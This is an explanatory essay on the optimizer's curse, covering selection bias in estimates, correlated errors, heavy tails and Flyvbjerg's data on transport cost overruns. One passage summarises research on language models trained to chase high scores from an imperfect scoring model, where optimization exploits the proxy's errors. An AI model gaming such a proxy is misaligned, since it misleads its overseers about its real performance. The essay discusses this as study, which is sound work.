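# The optimizer's curse in choosing projects and research agendas

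## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for an option chosen because it has the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated. It affects anyone who ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the top one, such as a ministry choosing a rail line, a firm choosing investments or a funder choosing between lines of research. This happens even when the estimates are honest and careful, because picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated by chance.

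Suppose a town wants a footbridge and will pay whatever the work turns out to cost. Three engineering firms give honest estimates of $9 million, $10.2 million and $10.8 million. The bridge would actually cost $10 million whichever firm built it, which is exactly the average of the three estimates. The town hires the $9 million firm and ends up paying $1 million more than it expected, even though no firm lied. In another town a different firm might have given the lowest estimate, but whichever firm estimates lowest has probably guessed too low, and that is the firm towns hire.

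### Value, estimate and error

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They wrote for decision analysts, who calculate the expected value of each option open to a client and recommend the highest. By an option's true value they mean the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. What the analyst has in practice is an estimate, perhaps the product of a $50,000 consulting study where finding the true value would cost millions. The error is the difference between them:

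estimate = true value + error

Error here includes bad assumptions, poor guesses and arithmetic mistakes as well as noise in data, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Someone who ranks the options by gut feeling instead of with a spreadsheet also makes errors, quite possibly larger ones.

An option's outcome can also differ from its true value, as when a well-judged drilling site comes up dry. Outcomes scatter around the true value, and this luck evens out over many decisions, but the gap between the estimates and the true values of the chosen options does not. The average of that gap is the expected disappointment. One bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of the curse. A long run of projects that mostly fall short of their estimates is better evidence, though other causes can produce the same pattern.

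Choosing the lowest cost is the same problem as choosing the highest value, with the sign reversed. A cost of $9 million is a value of minus $9 million, so an underestimate of cost is an overestimate of value. When projects also differ in their benefits, the chooser ranks them by benefit minus cost. A project can then rank first because its cost was underestimated, its benefit was overestimated, or both.

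### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard error of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, an analyst who picks the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

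The figure must be positive because the highest estimate is usually too high. It falls below the truth only if all three estimates do, and the chance of that is a half times a half times a half, or one in eight. The chooser therefore acts on an overestimate seven times in eight. The three errors still average zero, since the lowest estimate's error averages minus 0.85 and the middle one's averages zero. But the chooser never acts on the lowest estimate, so its error doesn't offset the error in the highest.

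Ben-Haim (2019) gives the general form of this result in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If all three options are truly worth μ and each estimate has a standard error of σ, the winning estimate averages μ + 0.85σ. For example, if three road schemes are each worth $50 million and each estimate has a standard error of $10 million, the winner will look worth $58.5 million on average. Ben-Haim compares the winning estimate to a student's best grade from a series of exams, which few teachers would consider a fair measure of the student.

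Smith and Winkler note that equal true values are in one sense the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not rank one option above another. When one option is truly far better than the others, it will usually be chosen even without a lucky error in its estimate, so the expected disappointment is smaller.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in the inflated expectation and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. When all three options were worth zero, there was nothing better to pick. But errors can also change the ranking. In an example of titotal's, one charitable programme would save 350 lives and another 400, but the evaluator overestimates the weaker programme by 100 and the stronger by 10. The evaluator therefore picks the weaker programme, with an estimate of 450 against 410. It saves 350 lives, which is 100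 fewer than expected and 50 fewer than the other programme would have saved.

How often the ranking goes wrong depends heavily on whether the estimates are equally noisy. When titotal simulated an evaluator ranking 30 programmes with errors of the same typical size, the top-ranked programme was the best in a narrow majority of runs, so choosing it was still sensible. In another simulation, half the programmes had errors four times as large. The two halves were equally good on average, but the highest estimate came from the noisier half 93% of the time, and most of those picks were mistakes.

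### Two meanings of "unbiased"

An analyst who promises unbiased estimates usually means that, for any true value, the estimates of options with that value average out to it. Such estimates are unbiased given the truth. The client is likely to hear a promise that projects estimated at $40 million will prove to be worth $40 million on average. Estimates that meet this second standard are calibrated given the estimate. An analyst's estimates can be perfectly unbiased given the truth and still fail to be calibrated given the estimate every time.

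Suppose an analyst estimates the value of ninety projects, of which thirty are worth 10, thirty are worth 20 and thirty are worth 30. In each group, the estimate is 10 too low for ten projects, exactly right for ten and 10 too high for ten. The table shows how many projects have each combination of true value and estimate.

| True value | Estimate 0 | Estimate 10 | Estimate 20 | Estimate 30 | Estimate 40 | Average estimate |
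|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – | **10** |
| 20 | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | **20** |
| 30 | – | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | **30** |
| **Average true value** | **10** | **15** | **20** | **25** | **30** | |

In each row of the table, the analyst's estimates average to the projects' true value, so projects worth 30 receive estimates averaging 30. The client doesn't know the true values, so they can only read down a column, which groups projects by estimate. The ten projects estimated at 40 are all worth 30, and the twenty estimated at 30 are worth 25 on average. Projects at the bottom of the range are underestimated, with those estimated at 0 worth 10, but nobody funds them.

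Now replace each estimate with the figure at the foot of its column, so that 40 becomes 30, 30 becomes 25 and 0 becomes 10. The new estimates are calibrated. A client who takes a project with the highest of them gets, on average, exactly what the estimate led them to expect. Selection does no damage here, since picking a column by its label does not alter what the column contains. Only estimates of the first kind are cursed. (When the values or errors of different options are connected, calibration has to hold given all the estimates together, and an option's own estimate is not enough.)

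After the repair, the estimates are no longer unbiased given the truth, since projects worth 30 now carry estimates of 20, 25 or 30, which average 25. Estimates that contain any error cannot be both calibrated and unbiased in this sense. If they are unbiased, error adds to the variation among the projects, so the estimates spread more widely than the true values, as they do in the table, where they run from 0 to 40. If they are calibrated, the true values must spread more widely than the estimates, because some uncertainty remains around each one.

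The correction also requires knowledge that the estimates alone do not contain. In this case, it required knowing that the pool held equal numbers of projects worth 10, 20 and 30. Statisticians use the term "prior" for the distribution of true values they expect before seeing an option's own estimate. Much of the practical difficulty in correcting for the curse is finding a credible prior.

The statistician Stephen Senn (2008), in *Transposed Conditionals, Shrinkage, and Direct and Indirect Unbiasedness*, calls the two properties direct and inverse unbiasedness. He compares confusing them to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European. He simulated 100,000 clinical trials of treatments whose true effects averaged zero. Each trial began with a small pilot, and about a quarter of the pilots gave statistically significant results. In that group, the pilot estimates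 averaged 1.38 while the true effects averaged 1.16. In the remaining trials, the estimates averaged minus 0.46 and the true effects minus 0.39. Over all the trials, both averages were zero, so a check of the whole set would have found no bias. The overestimate appears only when someone sorts the trials by result, as a person looking for a promising treatment does. Senn describes his simulated researchers as "experimental saints", so misconduct did not cause the overestimate.

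In *The bias-variance tradeoff* (2011), Gelman had made the related complaint that statisticians define bias relative to a true value they do not know. Someone choosing a project knows only its estimated value, so it is worth asking analysts for calibrated estimates.

### Similar effects

The winner's curse arises in auctions where several bidders estimate the worth of the same object. The most optimistic tends to bid highest, so the winner tends to overpay. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. The optimizer's curse requires only one chooser comparing several options. In the footbridge example, the town bore the extra million because it had agreed to pay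 the actual cost. If the firms had bound themselves to their figures, the low firm would have lost that money and suffered a winner's curse. The arithmetic is so similar that the terms overlap in use, and *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) applies the auction term to the inflated estimate of the best policy in a randomized trial.

Regression to the mean occurs when extreme measurements, high or low, tend to be closer to the average when repeated. It happens even when nobody is choosing between options. The economist Eric Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, observes that projects with unusually poor estimates also regress, upwards, but firms reject those projects. Managers therefore experience only the downward regression.

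The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's habit of underestimating how long their own plans will take, even when they know that similar plans ran late. This bias affects each estimate separately, so correcting it would not remove the optimizer's curse, which arises from choosing among estimates.

### Origins of the idea

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published the first account of this problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to prevent a repeat of a lease sale in which the company had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They reported that oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid less since 1950 than a local credit union. Their explanation already contained the optimizer's curse.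 They argued that a company's estimates could be right on average across all the tracts it bid for but too high for the tracts it won. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later modelling paper, quotes and supports this argument.

Later studies of the Gulf leases, which Thaler reviews, disagreed about whether the firms made money. Walter Mead and two colleagues calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease across 1,223 leases. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, calculated that the firms had made money, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had bid less. The evidence for overbidding is therefore stronger than the evidence for outright losses.

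In 1974, Keith Brown extended the idea from auctions to capital projects. He showed that if a firm considers many projects and adopts a few, the adopted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased over the whole set. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at large American companies in which 80% thought that capital spending proposals overstated revenue; 37% blamed intent and 36% blamed inexperience. Brown's argument implies that these officers could have seen similar shortfalls even if the forecasters had been honest and experienced.

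In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March called the gap between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise" and showed that it tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is high or there are many options. Thaler applies this to a university department hiring an assistant professor: the more candidates it interviews, the better its eventual choice will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

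When Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006, they argued that their own field had not properly understood it, and suggested that it might help explain why executives distrust the analyses they commission. Gelman recalled in a July 2026 note that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had been working on the same problem independently. Their 2007 paper, *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, considers a plan with many forks, each a choice between two branches, rather than Smith and Winkler's single choice among many options. An analyst who takes the better-looking branch at every fork, and then averages the estimates of those branches to value the whole plan, will overvalue it even if each choice was sensible.

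## Working out how large the bias is

How far the winning estimate overshoots depends on the number of options, the noise in their estimates, how much their true values differ, and whether their errors are correlated. If the estimates are unbiased given the true values, the winning one cannot be too low on average.

### The proof

The pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The chooser can't tell whether they are the same. We can imagine repeating the estimates many times while the true values stay fixed.

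- The pick's estimate is always at least as high as the best option's estimate, because the chooser took the highest one.
- The best option's estimate averages out to its true value, because the estimates are unbiased and nobody singled this option out for its estimate.
- The best option's true value is at least as high as the pick's, by definition.

Together these give:

average estimate of the pick ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the pick

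Ben-Haim and the essay *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) set out this argument. It doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large. The two ends of the chain are equal only if the errors can never change which option ranks first.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) treats the two gaps in the chain as separate problems. The first gap is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option. The second, called regret, is the value lost by picking something other than the best. In titotal's example of the two charitable programmes, each gap accounted for half of the disappointment of 100 lives. Someone setting a budget around the pick needs to know the sum of the two gaps, but regret is enough to tell whether a better choice was available.

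For costs, the signs reverse:

average lowest estimate ≤ lowest true cost ≤ average true cost of the project chosen

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the same downward bias for any procedure that minimises an estimated quantity. Here the inequality means that the average of a minimum can't exceed the minimum of the averages.

### Equal options and normal errors

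The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The size is easiest to work out when all the options have the same true value and their errors are independent and normal, with the same standard error σ. Then:

expected disappointment = c(n) × σ

Here n is the number of options and c(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. c(n) has no simple general formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values up to n = 200. It also gives an approximation, which in a spreadsheet is NORM.S.INV(0.5264^(1/n)). This is within about 0.04 of the exact value for every n in the table below.

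| Number of options, n | c(n), for normal errors | Highest possible multiple, for errors of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.78 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 |

If ten road schemes are each worth $50 million, and each estimate has a standard error of $10 million, the highest estimate will be $65.4 million on average. With a hundred such schemes, it will average $75.1 million. The bias rises slowly with the number of schemes but in direct proportion to the standard error. Halving the standard error would cut the bias for ten schemes from $15.4 million to $7.7 million, whereas halving the number of schemes would cut it only to $11.6 million.

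The last column shows how large the bias could be if the errors are not normal. It uses the formula (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), which *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) traces to two papers from 1954. The formula covers independent errors that all follow the same distribution, whatever its shape. The bias is largest when most estimates are slightly too low and a few are far too high. For two or three options, the shape hardly matters, so c(n) is a safe guide even if the shape is unknown. For a hundred options, the true bias could be almost three times what the normal calculation gives.

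### When the options really differ

Projects rarely have exactly the same true value, and differences between them reduce the average bias. With independent normal errors, the bias can't average more than c(n) × σ, whatever the true values are, because the chosen project's error can't be larger than the largest error in the set.

Smith and Winkler calculated the bias for three options whose true values are equally spaced, but the numbers in their 2006 paper were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to a fault in the simulation, and they published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. The table gives some of the corrected figures.

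| Distance between neighbouring options (standard errors) | Expected disappointment (standard errors) | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper gave the bias as 0.22 at a distance of 1.0 and 0.05 at a distance of 2.0, which made the curse seem to fade much faster with distance than it does. Those figures match the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, so they seem to leave out the regret, which is the value lost when the chooser picks a lesser option. At a distance of 1.0, the chooser picks one of the two lesser options 27% of the time, and the average loss across all choices is 0.32 standard errors. Adding this to 0.22 gives the corrected bias of 0.54.

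Suppose three schemes are truly worth $40 million, $50 million and $60 million, and each estimate has a standard error of $10 million. The expected disappointment is $5.4 million, compared with $8.5 million if all three were worth the same. The schemes would have to be about $20 million apart for the expected disappointment to fall to $2 million.

In practice nobody knows the true distances. What the chooser can see is the spread of the estimates, which combines the real differences with the errors. If the true values are themselves roughly normally distributed, and s is the standard deviation of the estimates, then:

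expected disappointment = c(n) × σ² / s

This is because the winning estimate is on average c(n) × s above the middle of the pack, and error makes up a share σ²/s² of the variance, and so the same share of the lead. If the ten road schemes had estimates with a standard deviation of $20 million, the expected disappointment would be $7.7 million. If the standard deviation were barely above $10 million, the estimates would give no sign that the schemes differ at all, and the figure would be close to the full $15.4 million. With only a handful of options, s is itself a rough number, so it's prudent to calculate the upper limit as well. (These formulas need a single σ. When some estimates are noisier than others, the noisy ones win too often, and the chooser has to adjust each estimate separately by shrinkage.)

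### Errors that move together

Value estimates for options that do the same job usually share some errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research and development project, all valued using the same guess at the chance of technical success. If that guess is too high, every strategy is overvalued.

The bias that comes from choosing is smaller when the estimates' errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be $1 million too high or $1 million too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the higher estimate is $0.5 million too high on average. If the errors always go in the same direction, the higher estimate is too high only half the time, and the average bias is zero. If the errors always go in opposite directions, the higher estimate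 is always $1 million too high.

Suppose, more generally, that every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, and that ρ is not negative. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses a standard way of writing such normal variables, which splits each one into a common part and a part of its own:

error = √ρ × common part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

The common part raises or lowers all the estimates by the same amount. It therefore can't affect which option wins, and over many rounds it averages zero. Only the option's own part is open to selection, and this is √(1 − ρ) times as large as the whole error. For options of equal true value, the result is:

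expected disappointment = c(n) × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get results for variables with any common correlation ρ from the results for independent variables. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) states explicitly that the correlation multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 71% of the bias and 0.9 leaves 32%. In simulations of investors picking the asset with the best past return for its risk, *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) found that the bias in the winner's uncorrected record vanished as the correlation approached one.

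Even when correlation between the errors reduces the bias, the winning estimate still contains the shared error, which the formula doesn't measure. Suppose ten equally good road schemes have estimates with a standard error of $10 million, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The bias from choosing is $4.9 million, compared with $15.4 million if the errors were independent. But the shared error has a standard deviation of $9.5 million, so it could easily make the winning estimate $10 million too high or too low.

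The common part of the error may not average zero either. If all ten estimates rest on the same outdated steel price, the winner carries that full error on top of the bias from choosing. Comparing the schemes with each other won't reveal the error, because it affects them all alike. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as what similar schemes ended up costing. A small bias from the formula therefore doesn't show that the winning estimate is sound.

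Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect of shared errors by comparing eight ways of running the same language model, for instance with and without worked examples in the prompt, on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They treated each version's accuracy on all 4,000 questions as its true score, then simulated choosing between the versions using only 64 questions. When each version answered eight questions of its own, the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. When all the versions answered the same 64 questions, the excess was about 3.5 points. Part of the reduction came from testing each version on eight times as many questions. The rest came from giving every version the same questions, so that an unusually easy set raised all their scores.

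The factor √(1 − ρ) depends on the errors being normal. For errors of other shapes, a correlation that isn't negative doesn't guarantee this reduction in bias. Viakhirev and colleagues proved that with ten equally noisy options, the bias can reach 2.85 standard errors if the errors are not negatively correlated, compared with at most 2.12 if they are independent. The extreme cases behind these limits are contrived, but they are a reason not to claim that correlation greatly reduces the bias when nobody has looked at how the errors arise.

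### An example with costs

Errors in cost estimates tend to be proportional to the project's cost. An estimator who is typically off by 20% on a $10 million bridge is more likely to be off by 20% on a $1 billion tunnel than by $2 million. Taking logarithms turns percentage errors into additive ones, so the same formulas apply.

Suppose ten projects would each truly cost 100, in whatever unit, and a ministry builds the one with the lowest estimate. The errors are independent, and the natural logarithm of each estimate is normally distributed around the logarithm of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of the estimates then fall between 74 and 135. The calculation has three steps:

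1. For ten options, c(n) is 1.54, so the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 below the truth in logarithms.
2. Since e^(−0.46) is 0.63, the typical lowest estimate is 63.
3. The project costs 100, which is 59% more than 63.

The ministry should therefore expect an overrun of about 59%, even though all ten estimators were honest and none leaned towards low figures. The ten estimates average about 105, so an auditor who checked them all would find them slightly too high on average. The overrun exceeds the 37% underestimate because the ministry measures it against the low estimate.

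If the errors in logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the 0.46 shrinks to 0.33, so the typical lowest estimate is 72 and the typical overrun is 39%. The shared error raises or lowers all the estimates in a round together. In about two rounds out of three, variation in the shared error alone would put the overrun between 12% and 71%.

The table gives the typical overrun for other numbers of projects and other sizes of error, assuming independent errors and equal true costs.

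| Number of projects | Log error 0.1 | Log error 0.2 | Log error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 18% | 29% |
| 10 | 17% | 36% | 59% |
| 30 | 23% | 50% | 85% |

The overruns will be smaller than these if the projects' true costs differ, and can be much larger if the estimates share a mistake. Suppose all ten estimators forgot the same item and came in 20% too low. That alone would cause a 25% overrun whichever project the ministry built. Combined with choosing the lowest of ten estimates whose other errors are independent, it lowers the typical winning estimate to 50 and raises the overrun to 98%. The two effects multiply, so a reviewer who corrects for only one will still substantially underestimate the cost.

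### Is an extreme estimate error or real?

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that a chooser can ignore them. Many real quantities have heavier tails, meaning extreme values occur far more often. What a chooser can infer from an extreme estimate depends on whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tail.

Suppose a funder reads thousands of proposals. One in a thousand is extraordinary and worth 100 more than the rest. One estimate in a hundred contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds 100 to it. When a proposal is estimated at 100 above the rest, a blunder is the explanation about ten times in eleven. If the rates were swapped, so that one proposal in a hundred was extraordinary and one estimate in a thousand contained a blunder, a proposal with that estimate would be extraordinary about ten times in eleven.

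Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They were studying how language models are trained to earn high scores from an imperfect scoring model, but two of their theorems apply to anyone who accepts only options with estimates above some threshold. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value.

- If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values a sufficiently lighter one, then as the bar rises the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of the whole pool. A chooser who insists on a spectacular estimate ends up with something no better than a random draw.
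- If the errors have a very light tail, as normal errors do, and there is no upper limit to the true values, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit as the bar rises.

The first result holds because when two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something huge, one of them is usually huge by itself. If only the error can be that large, the error must be the cause. Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and value are independent in their own field, and the same doubt applies to projects, because unusual proposals are often the hardest to estimate.

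The problem can be worse when the gap between a measure and the goal it stands for depends on the goal itself. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies how this gap affects the correlation between measure and goal as the chooser becomes more selective. If the gap is normally distributed, the correlation fades only very slowly. If it follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the correlation can become negative, so that a better score indicates a worse option. In an unfavourable case with an overall correlation of 0.9, choosing more selectively than the top 49% could do harm.

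Online experiments provide good evidence of the opposite situation. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews data from companies that test thousands of small product changes on randomly selected users. The errors in these tests are close to normal because the samples are so large, while studies at Bing, Facebook and eBay found that the true effects have heavy tails. At Bing, the typical change had a true effect several times smaller than the standard error of a test with 20 million users. A modest positive result was therefore mostly luck, even when it just reached statistical significance, but a huge one was probably genuine. Such outliers accounted for a large share of Bing's gains.

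Azevedo and colleagues advise firms to find out which situation they are in before doing any more elaborate analysis. Bing could do this because it had a long record of past tests. A ministry or research funder could compare its old estimates with what happened, paying particular attention to the largest misses. Without such a record, the chooser can at least consider how the estimate might have become so high. An estimate made by multiplying several guesses is likely to have a heavy-tailed error, because a few optimistic guesses compound, while a direct measurement on a large sample is much less likely to have one.

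### Options dropped before anyone estimated them

All the formulas need a value for n, and the number of options on the final list is often too small. A transport planner might sketch thirty routes, drop twenty-five after an afternoon's thought and send five to be costed. The planner estimated the merits of all thirty when choosing which to drop, even if nothing was written down, so n should be larger than five.

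The twenty-five dropped routes count towards n to the extent that the planner's first impression affects the final estimates. If the consultants start from the planner's sketches and keep the same assumptions about ground conditions, n is closer to thirty than to five, because the five routes were shortlisted partly on assumptions that were too optimistic about them, and the final estimates include the same errors. If the consultants start afresh with their own survey, the planner's errors don't enter the new estimates, and n is five. If the planner had dropped the twenty-five because they crossed a nature reserve, they would not count in either case, since they would never have been candidates.

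The same logic offers a way to avoid the bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if someone picks an option using one set of estimates and then values it using a second, independent and unbiased set, the second estimate has no selection bias. This holds however many options there were, so nobody needs to count them. The second estimate has to be independent, though. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which models fitted to separate samples agree closely but greatly overstate the value of the chosen policy, because they all have the same wrong form. A second team of consultants who use the first team's traffic model would give the same false reassurance.

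Repeated estimates of one option count as well. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, warn that investors who see only the best of many tested strategies will expect too much of it unless they know how many their adviser tried. An analyst who reworks a project's assumptions six times and submits the most attractive version has likewise made six estimates and reported the highest. These estimates will be highly correlated, so the bias is smaller than for six separate projects but still not zero.

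The value of n doesn't have to be exact. Mistaking fifty options for thirty only changes c(n) from 2.25 to 2.04, though mistaking thirty for five nearly halves the estimated bias. When the history of a shortlist is unclear, the planner can calculate the bias for both the shortest and the longest plausible list. With a standard error of $10 million and equally good routes, the bias is $11.6 million for a list of five and $20.4 million for a list of thirty.

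## How project approval favours understated costs

The calculations so far assumed that the estimators had no stake in the choice. In public works, the estimate often comes from whoever wants the project built, or from consultants they have hired. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the unfittest*, argued that competition for money then favours the projects with the most understated costs. His argument has five steps:

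1. Projects compete for limited funds, as when several cities apply for the same national transport grant.
2. The funder can't observe true costs and benefits, so it approves the projects that look best on paper.
3. Promoters know this, so they understate costs and overstate benefits.
4. Other things being equal, the projects with the largest misstatements look best and win approval.
5. During construction and operation the true figures emerge, so these same projects have the largest overruns and the largest shortfalls in benefits.

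Flyvbjerg calls the result an "inverted Darwinism". Only the third step involves a motive. The optimizer's curse would cause overruns without it, but the motive makes them larger by lowering estimates before anyone chooses a project. Researchers disagree about how much of this lowering is deliberate. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports that Peter Love, a professor of infrastructure, is still not persuaded by Flyvbjerg's explanation.

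### Two rail lines

Suppose a ministry can afford one of two rail lines with the same benefits. The northern line would truly cost $1,000 million, but its promoter understates this by 10% and estimates $900 million. The southern line would truly cost $1,200 million, but its promoter understates this by 30% and estimates $840 million.

The ministry picks the southern line, expecting to save $60 million. It pays $360 million more than the estimate, an overrun of 43%. Of that, $200 million is waste, because the northern line would have cost that much less. The ministry would have had to find the other $160 million anyway, since either line would have cost at least $1,000 million.

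The southern promoter had to understate the cost by more than 25% to win. If the northern promoter had been completely honest, an understatement of 17% would have been enough, so honesty by one promoter makes it easier for a less honest one to win.

Some American planners defended low estimates by arguing that a generous budget encourages contractors to spend it. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, reply that an understated project may displace one with higher returns. In the example, the public would come out ahead only if keeping contractors on a tight budget saved more than $200 million.

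### The record on costs

The 2002 article contains the cost data behind Flyvbjerg's account. It covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion. For each project, the researchers compared the final construction cost with the estimate when the decision to build was made, adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. The table gives the averages by project type and the results of a companion study of traffic forecasts.

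| What was forecast | Projects | Average difference from forecast | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rail | 58 | +44.7% | 38.4 |
| Cost of bridges and tunnels | 33 | +33.8% | 62.4 |
| Cost of roads | 167 | +20.4% | 29.9 |
| Rail passengers | 25 | −51.4% | 28.1 |
| Road vehicles | 183 | +9.5% | 44.3 |

Some promoters object to measuring cost overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build. They argue that this estimate is bound to be rough, and that a project may later gain safety features or other additions that make it a different project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that promoters sometimes leave out foreseeable items to win approval, and that later estimates can't have influenced the decision. The second reply is enough to justify using the early estimate when the question is whether the chooser had good information.

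The sample is not random. The researchers used every project they could find with usable records, starting from 343 and dropping 85, some because nobody could establish which year's prices an estimate used. They believe the remaining projects did better than average, since managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to withhold their accounts. In support of this, a group of Swedish road projects with figures from the national auditor, where this problem seemed not to arise, had higher overruns than the road projects as a whole.

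The overruns showed no sign of shrinking over the 70 years covered, although the researchers knew the year of decision for only 111 projects.

Roads overran by less than half as much as rail, and the way governments pay for them may be part of the reason. In the United States, a formula distributes most highway money among the states, while cities compete for discretionary transit grants. A highway department with a fixed budget has little to gain from a low estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation. The difference fits well with the idea that project approval favours understated costs, but rail projects may also be technically harder to estimate.

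### The record on demand

The companion study, *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005), compared forecast traffic with actual traffic in the first year of operation. It covered 210 projects in 14 countries but excluded two German rail projects as outliers, leaving the 208 in the table. Those two did best against their forecasts of all the rail projects. Including them reduces the average rail shortfall from 51.4% to 39.5%, which is still large.

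Overestimates of demand can also raise costs. Planners of Bangkok's Skytrain, an urban railway, expected 2.5 times as many passengers as it attracted. They built platforms too long for the trains that now run and bought carriages that stand idle.

Road forecasts were also poor, with half of them wrong by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often as too high. This doesn't fit easily with a general theory of survival of the unfittest. If funders had chosen roads largely for their forecast traffic, even honest errors should have left the chosen roads with less traffic than forecast. Perhaps the forecasts had little influence on which roads went ahead. Or forecasters may have shared an error that hid the effect. Danish forecasters adjusted their models to the fall in traffic after the oil crises of the 1970s and kept those assumptions into the 1980s, when traffic boomed, so they underestimated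 demand on one road after another.

The cost and demand figures for rail come largely from different projects, so combining them is risky. Flyvbjerg had both figures for only twelve urban rail projects. On average, these cost 40.3% more than forecast and carried 47.8% fewer passengers, or roughly 2.7 times the expected construction cost per passenger.

### A larger sample

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) extended the data to 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, including dams, power plants and buildings. Cost figures were available for 1,603 projects and benefit figures for 786, but only 327 had both. "Benefits" usually means use in the first year, such as the number of passengers. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two averages, which shows how far a typical forecast overstated benefits per dollar of cost.

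| Type | Average cost overrun | Benefits compared with forecast | Overstatement of benefits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 96% | −11% | 120% |
| Bus rapid transit | 41% | −58% | 236% |
| Rail | 40% | −34% | 112% |
| Tunnels | 36% | −19% | 68% |
| Power plants | 36% | −6% | 45% |
| Buildings | 36% | −1% | 37% |
| Bridges | 32% | −4% | 38% |
| Roads | 24% | −4% | 29% |

Flyvbjerg and Bester summarise the overstatement as roughly 50% to 200%, which is too high for half of the project types in their table. The figure for bus rapid transit is based on only six projects for cost and four for benefits. The figure for dams is also uncertain, because the article gives their average overrun as 96% in one place and 85% in another. A few enormous overruns also pull the averages up. The cost data have a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 724, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.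 A planner who wants to know what usually happens therefore needs the median as well as the average.

Flyvbjerg and Bester also acknowledge that choosing projects by their estimates could have produced some of these overruns and shortfalls even if every estimator was honest. A rejected project never has a final cost, so its estimate can't be checked against one. The averages therefore combine the effect of pressure from promoters with the effect of choosing by estimate.

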